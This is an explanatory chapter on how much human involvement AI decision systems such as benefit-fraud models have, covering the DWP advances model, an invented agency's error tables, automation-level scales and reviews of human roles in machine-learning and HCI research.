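# Levels of human involvement in AI decision systems, from full automation to human review

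## The parts of an AI decision system and the people in it

An AI decision system sorts, scores or decides cases about people. Some rank job applicants, while others pick out posts for removal from a platform, score child-welfare referrals or check benefit claims for fraud. Each is built around a model, a program that uses patterns learned from past cases to give a new case a score or category. The model determines very little by itself, because people have to choose which scores count as high, what happens to a case with a high score, who looks at it and what that person sees. The term "AI decision system" therefore covers the trained model together with the rules, staff and procedures that turn its output into a decision about a case.

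The people and procedures around a model can matter as much as the model itself. Two agencies could run identical software, but one might stop payment on every claim with a high score while the other sends such claims to a caseworker, who pays them the next morning.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses such a system. People who have just claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for those on low incomes, can request a repayable advance to live on until their first regular payment. A model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's public collection of algorithm records. An employee then approves or declines requests with a high score.

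### From data to appeal

Engineers call the steps from raw records to a working system the pipeline. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) trace it from data collection through model development and evaluation to deployment, and identify six sources of harm. Their list of steps ends once the model is in use, but the decision subject (the person about whom the system decides) is mostly involved after that, when the system makes its decision and, if it goes badly, during the appeal.

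An AI decision system begins with data. An engineer or data scientist chooses whose records to use and which facts about each person to keep, often from whatever the organisation already stores. When the Municipality of Amsterdam piloted its "smart check" model on social assistance applications in 2023, someone had to choose the 15 data points the model used. The person at this step can change which people the model has examples of and what information it has about them. If engineers collect data through smartphone apps, to use one of Suresh and Guttag's examples, the dataset will tend to include too few older and poorer people, and a model trained on it will probably do worse on them.

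A label is the answer attached to a past case, such as "fraudulent" or "honest", which the model learns to reproduce. Some labels come from crowd workers, who do small tasks online for small payments, and some come from domain experts such as doctors or lawyers. Others are decisions that caseworkers made in their ordinary work and that later became training data. The DWP model learns from labels of this last kind, the recorded outcomes of past advance requests. Who supplies the labels can change which answers the model learns to give.

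The files record what a caseworker concluded, not whether fraud occurred. Suresh and Guttag call such a stand-in a proxy, and give the use of "arrested" for "crime" as another example. They also describe two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and she improves it by adding more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates. He also adds more data on women, but the model doesn't improve because his labels are human ratings of candidates and the new ones have the same bias. Someone had to question the target itself, which is a job for managers and domain experts at least as much as for engineers. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (2025), which examines this choice of target, draws on earlier research that identifies bad prediction targets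 as a major reason predictive systems fail the people who use them.

During training, the engineer tries several kinds of model and several settings, compares them on cases held back for the purpose, and keeps the best. The engineer also chooses the measure used to compare them, and that choice can change which mistakes the finished model makes. Domain experts sometimes take part in training. *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning* (Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin, 2021) describes a text classifier in which experts could specify how much a given feature mattered.

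In evaluation, engineers test the model on cases that were not used to build it and count its errors, while domain experts may review individual outputs. These people can influence whether the system goes live or send it back for more work, but they usually have no power over individual claims. Their findings can also become outdated. DWP piloted a housing benefit tool, which did not use machine learning, and found that 64% of the claims it flagged as high risk were in fact wrong. In the first three years after the pilot, when the tool was in use, the figure was 37%, 34% and 37%, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Suresh and Guttag warn that the population a system is used on may differ from the one its developers tested it on, which is one possible explanation for the drop.

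Once a model is deployed, supervisors and managers have most of the power. They set the threshold, the score above which the system flags a case, and decide what happens when a case is flagged. For a time, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions stopped payment on flagged Universal Credit claims while a person reviewed them, as described in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023). By January 2024, the department had stopped routinely suspending payments, after complaints from claimants and elected representatives. That change could help every honest person with a flagged claim without any change to the model.

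Supervisors can also act on patterns that no single file reveals. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared claimants aged 55 to 65 with those aged 35 to 44. The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer the older group to staff, but staff were only 0.58 times as likely to refuse the older group's requests once referred. DWP decided to retrain the model, which changes future scores but does nothing for older claimants whose money had already come late.

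The decision step may include a reviewer, such as a caseworker, content moderator or doctor. A reviewer examines a single case before the decision takes effect and can change the result for that person. DWP's reviewers don't see the risk score or learn that a model sent them the case, and the department mixes in control cases so that a referral is not in itself a sign of guilt. In some other systems, no person is involved in this step and the score takes effect directly.

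Official descriptions of this step need careful reading. DWP states that there is "always a human intervention and decision", but in the same entry it measures delays against requests "that are approved automatically". A person therefore decides before a high-scoring request is refused, but apparently not before a low-scoring one is paid. Asked about referrals by AI in October 2026, the government denied that the department uses such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", in an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The following month the department was testing a model that selects Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The two statements are compatible because a review is not a fraud investigation, though a claimant under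 review may still have to find old bank statements.

Appeal is the last stage, and the first in which the decision subject has a formal part. She can challenge the decision and bring new evidence, and an appeal officer or tribunal can reverse it. Claimants who are refused an advance can appeal in the ordinary way, with no separate process for cases the model selected. In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026), Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, says that decision subjects cannot exercise their rights unless they know when an automated tool played a part. The DWP arrangement can make this harder, because an employee who doesn't know that a model selected the case can't tell the claimant.

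The Guardian's 2023 diagram shows the pipeline as a loop, in which the outcome of each review goes back into the algorithm. The reviewer therefore also labels data for the algorithm. In the advances system, she evaluates it too, because DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses payment. If she wrongly refuses an honest claimant who never appeals, DWP counts the referral as correct, and the case may be used to train the next model as an example of fraud.

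### The two research traditions

Two groups of researchers study these systems, and they tend to look at different parts of the pipeline. One group, in machine learning and data science, builds and evaluates models. A typical paper proposes a method and reports whether it makes fewer errors than other methods on cases held back from training. This work involves people mainly as a way to improve the model. Maadi and colleagues reviewed research on "human-in-the-loop" machine learning, mostly from 2015 to 2020, and sorted the human contributions into preparing data, building the model, and evaluating and refining it. Labelling was the most common contribution. In much of this literature, "in the loop" therefore means that a person helped to train the model, not necessarily that anyone checks a decision before it reaches the person it affects.

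Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) design computing systems and study how people use them. They interview and survey people, watch them work, and run experiments on how they respond to a screen. *Improving fairness in machine learning systems* (2018), for example, draws on interviews and a survey of industry practitioners. One interviewee designed software that grades essays automatically, and her team suspected that irrelevant factors were influencing the human scorers who supplied the training data. An engineer on the team wanted to test the scorers by slipping in artificial essays, with the same content rewritten in the style of another social group, to see whether the scores changed. The interview revealed this concern, which a benchmark score would not have shown. In *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches*, Hashky and Ragan (2026) make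 a similar distinction in research on AI bias, between HCI's participatory design and machine learning's technical, data-driven methods.

### An invented benefits agency

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year, of which 5,000 are fraudulent and 95,000 are honest. Its model, trained on caseworkers' past decisions, gives every claim a fraud-risk score, and the system flags any claim that scores above a threshold. The agency decides separately what happens to a flagged claim. It could stop the money, send the file to a caseworker, or do something in between.

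In one year the results look like this.

| Invented agency | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Honest claims | 2,850 | 92,150 | 95,000 |
| All claims | 6,850 | 93,150 | 100,000 |

A false positive is an honest claim that the system flags, and a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it lets through. There are 2,850 false positives and 1,000 false negatives. The model catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags only 3% of honest claims, but of the 6,850 people in the "flagged" column, 2,850 are honest, or about 42%. A caseworker who treats a flag as near-proof of fraud will be wrong about two in every five people flagged.

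Both percentages are correct, because the 3% is a share of all honest claimants and the 42% is a share of everyone flagged. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 19 to 1, so even 3% of them is a large number of people. The share of flagged claimants who are honest rises as fraud becomes rarer. If only 1,000 of the 100,000 claims were fraudulent and the model kept the same error rates, it would flag 800 fraudulent claims and 2,970 honest ones, and 79% of flagged claimants would be honest.

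Overall accuracy hides the problem. The invented model gets 96,150 claims right out of 100,000, or about 96%, but a system that never flagged anybody would score 95%. Comparisons with chance can mislead as well. DWP's fairness assessment puts the advances model at 2.9 times as effective at finding fraud as a random control sample. Fraud is nearly twelve times as common among the invented agency's flagged claims as among its claims in general, and two in five of those claimants have still done nothing wrong. (The department's control sample deliberately mixes high-scoring and low-scoring requests, so the two multiples aren't strictly comparable.)

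Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose the agency raises it, and the system now flags 3,000 fraudulent claims and 950 honest ones. The honest share of flagged claimants falls to 24%, but 2,000 frauds get through instead of 1,000. Suppose the agency instead lowers the threshold, and the system flags 4,500 fraudulent claims and 9,500 honest ones. Then 68% of flagged claimants are honest, and any caseworkers who review flagged claims have 14,000 files to read instead of 6,850. An engineer can calculate how many more honest people the system flags for each additional fraud it catches. How many the agency should accept isn't an engineering question, though in practice it can easily get settled as if it were.

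A figure of 42% is plausible. In the housing benefit system, roughly two-thirds of flagged claims turned out to be legitimate, but the reviews still saved £2.71 for every pound spent on them in 2021–22.

An outsider can't do this calculation for the advances model from the department's published figures. Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that over three years staff had rejected about 7,000 requests that the model identified as high risk. He didn't say how many people the model flagged and staff then cleared. The department withholds the scale of the model's use, and its fairness tables give ratios between groups, not counts. Even the total amount of fraud is uncertain because, as Schofield explained, the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure it. The invented agency's table includes the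 true answer for every row, which no real agency has.

People also discover the two errors in different ways. Someone whose fraudulent claim is approved won't complain, so an agency finds false negatives only if it looks for them, as DWP does by sending staff a random sample of low-scoring requests. A claimant who is wrongly flagged knows there is a problem. How much the flag harms her depends on what happens next. Among advance requests that the model flagged and an employee then approved, the median delay was one day. If the employee refused her request, she would have no advance to live on while she waited for her first payment.

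One of the 2,850 claimants knows that her claim is honest but may not know that a model flagged it. The engineer sees her only as one error in a total, if she is counted at all. The caseworker has her file and a few minutes to read it. If she is wronged, which of these three people can notice, and which can act?

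## How to tell what level of human involvement a system has

Only someone with power over a decision can correct it, and a system's label seldom shows who has that power. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that "human-in-the-loop" can mean people who label training data, or a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation but may never do so.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote a typical definition of "human in the loop", which requires human input "at some level", and call it so vague that it is practically meaningless. They trace the term to the engineering of remote-controlled machines, where an operator received sensor readings and sent commands back to the machine. In everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means giving her information. A supervisor who gets a weekly report on a benefits system is in the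 loop in this everyday sense, but she may have no way to control the system.

To tell what level of human involvement a system has, it helps to ask which decision is at issue, what happens if the person does nothing, and what the person can do and when.

### Four questions to ask

Whether a system has a human in the loop can depend on which of its decisions you look at. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless she overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for her to intervene. Similarly, in a benefits system, paying a claim, holding the money and refusing the claim are separate decisions, and staff may have different powers over each. It helps to write the decision down as a sentence about one person, such as "the agency refuses this woman's claim".

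**What happens if the person does nothing?** Suppose the caseworker goes home ill and nobody replaces her. If refusals stop going out, the system can't issue them without her. If they keep going out, the system issues them by default and she can at most intervene.

The workflow diagram isn't good evidence of how much human involvement a system has. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on AI systems that write software, warns that the word "gate" in a diagram implies a control that the software may not have. In one case, a required program was missing and the check stopped enforcing anything, which engineers call failing open. An agency can test for this by leaving a dummy claim unsigned, or by switching off the review screen, and seeing whether a refusal letter goes out.

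The level of human involvement depends partly on what the person can do. They may only be able to stop a decision, or they may be able to choose between outcomes or correct a fact and have the system decide again. The effect of stopping a decision also matters. If the person stops a refusal of benefits, the claimant could get paid, or could go without money while the file sits in a queue.

**When can the person act?** A person may act before a decision takes effect, after it does, or in advance by setting rules for future cases. Only acting before the decision takes effect can spare the claimant harm, unless a rule set earlier covers the case. The order of events matters more than the number of hours. If an agency holds a batch of refusals for a week until someone has read them, that person can still act in time, but a correction made an hour after the claimant's rent payment bounced is too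 late to prevent that harm.

### The ten-level scale

Engineers had a scale for human involvement long before anyone used machine learning on benefit claims. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) ranked ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale roughly as follows.

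| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it is programmed to judge that necessary |
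| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

A single level is too crude to describe most systems, so Parasuraman and colleagues applied the levels separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A benefits agency might automate almost everything except the choice. Its software would fetch the payroll records, compute the risk score and, once a caseworker had decided what to do, send the letter. Parasuraman and colleagues intended the scheme to help designers decide what to automate and how far, and it's still a decent way to describe a system.

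Baum and Laux object that the scale treats the move from level 5 to level 6 as one more increment, even though it gives the person a different kind of role. If she stays silent, the action goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

The invented agency from the previous section shows how much can depend on this. Suppose it proposes to refuse all 6,850 flagged claims, 2,850 of them honest, but has staff to read only 3,000 files in time. At level 5, the other 3,850 refusals wait. At level 6 they go out unread, and if the unread files are like the rest, about 1,600 of them belong to honest people. (Waiting can do harm too, if the agency holds the money meanwhile, but at least a manager can see the queue growing.)

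### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux base their own classification on this difference. They define a person as in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without her contribution. They call her role constitutive and compare her to a gate.

A person is on the loop, meaning she has a corrective role, if two conditions hold. First, every default run of the process, in which nobody outside it intervenes, produces a decision without her. Second, in at least one possible run, she intervenes and prevents, changes or overrides the decision or the process itself.

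These definitions describe the whole process, so a single case can mislead. If a caseworker with a veto cancels one refusal, that claimant's result depended on her just as much as if the agency had required her approval. The difference is that the decisions she didn't touch took effect without her approval. When she watches and lets a good decision through, she changes nothing, but Baum and Laux count her vigilance as a large part of oversight because she would have stopped a bad one.

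Corrective roles differ in timing. In real-time (synchronous) correction, a person can intervene before a decision takes effect. In delayed (asynchronous) correction, a person reviews logs or totals afterwards and changes how the system treats later cases. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied an example of delayed correction over three months in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read logs of conversations between students and an AI learning assistant after the students had received their answers, and commented on at least five a week. The lecturer used the tutors' collected feedback to update the model only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

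In anticipatory correction, a person sets limits before the system acts. For example, a benefits supervisor might forbid the system from refusing any claim from a household with a newborn. Baum and Laux count this as human involvement only if she can see how the live system behaves and revise the limits. If nobody can change them later, the limits are an ordinary design choice.

Neither delayed nor anticipatory correction lets anyone intervene in an individual decision while it is being made. DWP's decision to retrain its advances model did not allow this either, and people already harmed need someone to reopen their cases. An appeal can do that, but it is a new decision with its own default. Usually, the refusal stands until an officer acts.

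Baum and Laux also ask whether the person could have reached her judgment without the system. A radiologist who examines a mammogram herself could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality overlay could not, at least not with the same content. This question is independent of the gate-or-switch one. A hospital doctor who can override an early-warning system may, after years of using it, have adopted its criteria for a high-risk patient, and she will apply them even when she overrides it. DWP's reviewers, who don't see the risk score, are much closer to the radiologist.

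### Stopping, choosing and reshaping

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) starts from how the person can affect the result. It illustrates three set-ups with a program that plans a car journey.

In trivial monitoring, the driver enters her start and destination, and the program gives her one route to take or ignore. In an endpoint action, it offers several routes, perhaps the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and she picks one. In an involved interaction, she might start by saying she wants to visit her sibling. The program asks when she is travelling, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming with her, and each answer can affect the next question. It may then recommend taking the train or travelling on a different day.

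The formal version comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what programs can compute. It uses an oracle machine, a program T that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. In Chiodo and colleagues' model, the outside source is the person, represented by a function *f* that takes a question and returns an answer. Together, T and *f* compute a result that either one may not be able to compute alone.

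A system's level of human involvement depends heavily on whether it makes "real queries". A real query is a point where the program pauses for a person's answer, and different answers leave different sets of final outputs possible. If every answer leaves the same set possible, the person can't affect the result by answering, and the query isn't real. The power to halt the program with no output doesn't count towards making a query real.

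- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. For a case *x* the program's output is some *g(x)*, whoever is watching, unless she halts it first. Here *g* is a total function, one with an output for every input.
- **An endpoint action** has exactly one real query, and it comes last. The program turns the case into a question *r(x)*, and the person's answer, *f(r(x))*, is the output. This is a many-one reduction: the program has reduced the whole problem to one question for the oracle.
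- **An involved interaction** has more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed beforehand. The program asks *q₁ = r(x)*, gets *a₁ = f(q₁)*, computes a new question *q₂* from both *x* and *a₁*, and so on. This is a Turing reduction, which allows repeated questions with computation in between.

Counting the questions on a screen won't settle which set-up a system has. Twenty fixed yes-or-no questions may look like an involved interaction, but because no question depends on an earlier answer, they amount to one choice from a list of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, options. Chiodo and colleagues place this case between an endpoint action and a full involved interaction. (For a human being, of course, twenty questions are a great deal easier than a list of a million.)

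A program might also collect a person's answers and ignore them. An auditor can test for this by rerunning an old claim with different answers. If the result changes, the answers mattered for that claim. To show that the program always gives the person a real say, the auditor would have to analyse the program itself, which Chiodo and colleagues admit is hard.

### Three versions of the benefits agency

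Suppose the invented agency uses the same model in three ways when deciding whether to refuse one flagged claim. In the first, the refusal goes out immediately, and a manager who reads monthly totals can change the threshold. In the second, the refusal goes out after two days unless a caseworker cancels it. In the third, nothing goes out until a caseworker decides whether to pay or refuse the claim.

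| | Immediate refusal | Two-day veto | Required decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| If staff do nothing | Refusal goes out | Refusal goes out after two days | No refusal goes out |
| Caseworker's power over the claim | None | Cancel | Pay or refuse |
| Gate or switch | Switch for later cases only (the manager) | Real-time switch | Gate |
| Set-up | No person involved in the single decision | Trivial monitoring | Endpoint action |

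The first version is fully automatic because each decision takes effect without review, even though the manager has some control over later decisions.

The two-day veto is harder to classify than the table suggests. If cancelling halts the process and another team has to start again, the caseworker is doing trivial monitoring, but if cancelling means that the agency pays the claim, she is in effect choosing between paying and refusing, which makes her part a real query. This often happens when a decision has only two possible outcomes, since blocking one can amount to choosing the other.

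The third version would become an involved interaction if the caseworker could correct an income figure, have the claim rescored, find that the new score depended on a missing tenancy agreement, ask for the document and continue from there.

A system's level of human involvement depends on which decision is being classified. Suppose the third agency automatically holds a claimant's money while her file waits, as DWP once did with flagged Universal Credit claims. A person must be involved in its refusals but not its holds, and for someone with no savings, the hold may be what does the damage. All three versions also pay the 93,150 unflagged claims, including 1,000 fraudulent ones, without anyone looking at them. If the third agency advertises a "human in the loop", the claim is true of its refusals but of almost nothing else it does.

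### Hard cases

Suppose a caseworker has to sign every refusal, and signs all 6,850 without opening a file. Under Baum and Laux's definition she is in the loop, because no refusal goes out without her signature. But they don't think she is overseeing anything, and Faas and colleagues, including Baum, write that a gate people pass routinely "supplies no oversight at all". *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, separates ceremonial review (formal sign-off) from substantive review (actively questioning the evidence), a difference that an organisation chart would not show.

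A human can also have a formal veto that is useless in practice. In March 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but warned the human operator only 0.2 seconds before, about as long as a person takes to react. The operator, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The operator did have the power to intervene, since someone watching the road could have braked earlier, but the warning added almost nothing to that power.

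Read literally, Baum and Laux's definition of a switch requires only that some intervention be possible, so a very short window might satisfy it. Their discussion of emergency braking is stricter, because they don't regard the driver as meaningfully on the loop in real time if the car acts too fast for the driver to correct it. An agency should therefore measure its veto window from when a caseworker can open the file, since a two-day window that begins on a Friday evening may contain no working hours.

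A system is hardest to classify when people always follow its score. SCHUFA, a German company, supplies banks with scores for how likely people are to repay credit. The banks made the lending decisions but relied heavily on the scores, and in 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the arrangement as a weak endpoint action that the court treated as trivial monitoring. Under Baum and Laux's definitions, one could instead describe two processes: scoring, which ran without a person, and lending, which needed one. This description seems more useful to a refused applicant, who must decide whether to challenge SCHUFA or the bank.

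A reviewer who always agrees with the system may still be thinking, since agreement is reasonable when the score is very accurate. In the invented agency, where the true answers are known, constant agreement would be strong evidence that the reviewer had stopped thinking. A caseworker who upheld 99% of flags would clear about 69 people and refuse at least 2,780 honest ones.

### Where the two schemes disagree

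The schemes conflict when the agency requires a caseworker's approval but she can only approve or reject. Baum and Laux place her in the loop because the refusal can't take effect without her. Chiodo and colleagues call this arrangement trivial monitoring, which they equate with being on the loop, because she can't change the program's output. The reverse happens with a supervisor who may rewrite any decision but doesn't have to look at it. Baum and Laux place her on the loop, while Chiodo and colleagues would count her rewriting as a real query, because in their formal model it makes no difference whether the program requested her input. That model also omits timing. To judge a system, it makes sense to use Baum and Laux's questions about defaults and timing, and Chiodo and colleagues' question about the person's powers.

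Other authors use the same words differently. *Metis AI* (2026) uses "constitutive" only when a person does the task herself with AI support, and calls approve-or-reject review "supervisory". Some researchers prefer the term "AI-in-the-loop" when a person decides with a model's help.

Researchers also disagree about which arrangement is preferable. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction, because it gives a person more chances to influence the result and because each question reveals something about what the program is doing. They concede that after a long exchange it becomes hard to tell whose contribution caused a bad outcome. Baum and Laux worry that someone who takes part in a process will lack the distance to oversee it, and they argue that a well-prepared person with a veto can protect people better than one who approves everything with little thought. An agency could use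 both arrangements, with a caseworker closely involved in each case and an independent supervisor monitoring the pattern of decisions. Neither paper tests which arrangement catches more errors.

Neither scheme measures how well the person does the job. Baum and Laux say that their categories describe causal structure and don't guarantee effective oversight, and Chiodo and colleagues don't assume that the human oracle is correct or even consistent. If a caseworker in the third version of the agency tossed a coin over every flagged claim, she would still be in the loop and performing an endpoint action. On average, she would refuse 1,425 honest people and pay 2,000 fraudulent claims.

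## What people do in machine-learning papers and in HCI papers

Critics often say that machine-learning and data-science papers use people only to label data and evaluate models, while HCI papers involve them more deeply. Kim, Razi and colleagues (2021), in *A Human-Centered Systematic Literature Review of Cyberbullying Detection Algorithms*, repeat an earlier reminder that humans are more than "a source of labels". Whether the critics are right matters to anyone designing an AI decision system, because she will probably use methods from both kinds of paper and may also adopt their assumptions about people.

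Most machine-learning papers give people small roles, as critics say, but they rely most often on engineers and have people evaluate models less often than critics suggest. HCI papers give people more varied roles, though mostly in the research itself and seldom in live decisions.

### A hundred papers on reducing bias

Hashky and Ragan make the most direct comparison, in a review of 100 papers from 2018 to 2024 that proposed ways to reduce bias in AI. Half came from three machine-learning conferences: ICML (21 papers), NeurIPS (15) and AAAI (14). The rest came from four conferences that they count as HCI: FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency (32 papers); CHI, the main HCI conference (10); HCOMP, on crowdsourcing (5); and IUI, on user interfaces (3).

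Their search terms left out words about people because authors often don't mention the people their methods depend on. That makes the sample a fairer test than Maadi and colleagues' review, which started from research on "human-in-the-loop" learning and so was certain to find human involvement.

For each paper, Hashky and Ragan asked whose work the proposed solution would require. One solution can need several kinds of people, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

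| Whose work the solution requires | Share of papers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI practitioners | 97% | A data scientist rebalances a dataset before training |
| Policymakers | 16% | A hospital adopts an ethical framework for clinical tools |
| Annotators (labellers) | 9% | A crowd worker considers how peers would label the same post |
| Domain experts | 5% | Activists help to design a dataset on the killing of women |
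| End users | 4% | Social workers keep the final say over a risk score |

The 97% is less informative than it looks, because almost any method needs someone to implement it. The 9% for annotators is more surprising, because Maadi and colleagues had found labelling to be the most common human contribution. Annotators are probably rare here because many of these papers start from datasets that already include labels, so the researchers had no need to recruit labellers. Seventeen of the papers used Adult, a table of US census records, and 15 used COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants.

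The list doesn't include decision subjects. The "end users" are mostly people who work with a system's output, such as social workers or recruiters. In many of the papers, decision subjects appear only as records in the data.

Hashky and Ragan also rated how deeply each solution involves people. Low involvement means a single or occasional contribution. For instance, an engineer might install a clustering algorithm modified to treat groups more equally, which then runs by itself. Medium involvement means practitioners contribute regularly, for instance by estimating parameters and refining data as a broader technical framework requires. High involvement means people interact with the system continuously and make decisions with large effects. This level includes design guidelines, ethical frameworks, interactive tools, and systems that a person can override.

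They assigned these levels largely by type of solution. Applied to their own counts, their rule puts about 58 papers (the specific algorithms) at the low level, 14 (the algorithmic frameworks) at the medium level and 21 (the guidelines and non-algorithmic frameworks) at the high level, with seven tools and techniques split between low and high. This makes the comparison between the fields partly circular, because HCI papers come out as involving people more when HCI conferences publish more guidelines and guidelines count as high involvement. A guideline involves people only if someone follows it, so the levels describe how much human involvement a proposal would require if adopted.

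The ratings also don't measure power over a decision. One paper rated "high" presents a tool that lets a practitioner click on the part of an image a neural network should attend to. A social worker who can overrule a risk score gets the same rating, although only the social worker is handling a family's case.

Another reason for caution is that Hashky and Ragan often had to infer the roles from context, because the papers didn't name them. (They take this omission as a sign that the researchers hadn't thought much about who would be involved, which seems fair.) They also left out papers that only detect or audit bias, so their sample probably understates how often people evaluate systems. And the sample covers only work on bias, a subject on which machine-learning researchers may well think about people more than usual.

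Research methods differ more clearly. Researchers at all three machine-learning conferences ran experiments on existing data. Those at the HCI conferences also ran experiments with users, conducted interviews and surveys, wrote case studies and designed systems together with the people concerned. Hashky and Ragan note that the machine-learning papers proposed no non-algorithmic solutions.

Even here, a lot depends on counting FAccT as HCI. Twenty of its 32 papers proposed algorithms, and it draws authors from several disciplines, so one could reasonably count much of it as machine learning. Without FAccT, only 18 HCI papers remain, too few to say much about the field.

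### How often machine-learning researchers collect data from people

A cruder test is whether the researchers collected original data from human participants. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to read every paper from AAAI in 2021 to 2023 and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022, and found that roughly 9% met this test.

At most 9% of the papers studied people using a system, and the share is probably a good deal lower. McKee defines a participant as a living person who provides information to researchers, and argues that crowd workers who label data should have the same protections as other participants. The Association for Computational Linguistics' responsible research checklist, however, separates annotators from human subjects. If the language model followed McKee's broad definition, some of the 9% will be papers whose only participants were labellers.

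Most papers that collected human data gave few details about how participants were treated. Only about 26% reported an independent ethical review, 18% reported consent and 25% reported payment. McKee describes such reporting as standard practice in psychology and HCI. The share of papers reporting an ethical review was 54% at NeurIPS but only 10% at AAAI. Some authors may have obtained a review without mentioning it, but the omissions suggest that work with human participants was not yet routine in machine learning.

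The count is also several years old. McKee already thought developers of large language models were recruiting annotators at a rapidly growing rate, so the share could be higher now.

### Algorithms for decisions about people

Conference-wide counts include a lot of research with no decision subject, such as work on recognising handwritten digits. HCI researchers have also reviewed the algorithms that other researchers propose for particular kinds of decisions about people. Five of these reviews use Baumer's framework of three strategies for making algorithm design more human-centred.

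- **Theoretical design** uses the behavioural and social sciences to choose what a model predicts and from which facts, and to interpret its results.
- **Participatory design** gives the people who will use the system, or live with its decisions, a part in designing and evaluating it.
- **Speculative design** means thinking through how people might use the system in future, and what harm could follow.

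A designer can use all three approaches together. The hypothetical benefits agency from the earlier sections might consult research on why people misreport their income, ask claimants and caseworkers which mistakes should count as fraud, and work out what would happen to a family wrongly flagged the week before rent is due.

*A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2020) applied the framework to the US child welfare system, and Kim and colleagues applied it to cyberbullying detection. *A Human-Centered Systematic Literature Review of the Computational Approaches* (Razi, Kim and colleagues) covered the detection of online sexual grooming, trafficking and harassment. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Decision-Making in Higher Education* (McConvey, Guha and Kuzminykh, 2023) covered models that universities might use to predict grades or dropout.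 *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (Moon and Guha, 2024) covered models that predict who will become homeless or allocate housing support.

| Subject | Works reviewed | Main number |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 50 | 1 built its model on child-welfare theory |
| Cyberbullying | 56 | 3 had people evaluate the model |
| Online sexual risk | 73 | 3 included a user study |
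| Higher education | 62 | 3 took a participatory approach |
| Homelessness | 57 | 9 examined fairness or bias |

These numbers measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. The two rows on evaluation are evidence against the idea that machine-learning papers use people as evaluators, because most authors evaluated their models by computing a score on held-out data. Of the three cyberbullying papers with human evaluation, two used experts, and neither described the experts' qualifications. One of the user studies on sexual risk gave more detail about its evaluators, who were specialists from law enforcement and charities. They judged a tool that detects searches for child abuse material.

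People do appear as labellers, but about four in five of the cyberbullying papers took their labels from outside sources, such as existing datasets or crowd workers. Only 12.5% used expert annotators. Kim and colleagues also found that many papers simplified the concept of bullying. Psychologists usually distinguish bullying from other aggression by repetition and an imbalance of power, but only 45% of the papers included repetition in their definition and 38% included power. A labeller who follows a definition with neither will mark a single insult between equals as bullying.

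The most widely used data source in research on sexual risk was a collection of chats between convicted offenders and adult volunteers posing as children. Razi and colleagues accept that such chats may be adequate for recognising predators, but the chats are a poor guide to how real children behave, and so to spotting a child in danger. Only four of the 73 papers took account of the views of people who had experienced the risk themselves.

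The higher-education models have a similar gap. Eighteen of the 62 papers used records from online learning platforms, such as logins and clicks on videos, as signs of engagement. McConvey and colleagues found no paper that questioned this assumption or supported it with educational theory. A lecturer or student could have pointed out that someone who logs in once a week, downloads everything and studies offline could look like a likely dropout.

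The child welfare review is weak evidence about machine-learning papers, because 40 of its 50 works came from social-science venues and only three from computer science. Yet Saxena and colleagues found that social scientists who set out to build a predictor also tended to leave out the people around it. Only one work used any information about caseworkers, such as their caseloads or training, although child-welfare researchers have linked caseworker turnover to children being moved repeatedly between homes. Whether a paper covers these people may depend more on what it is meant to produce than on its authors' department.

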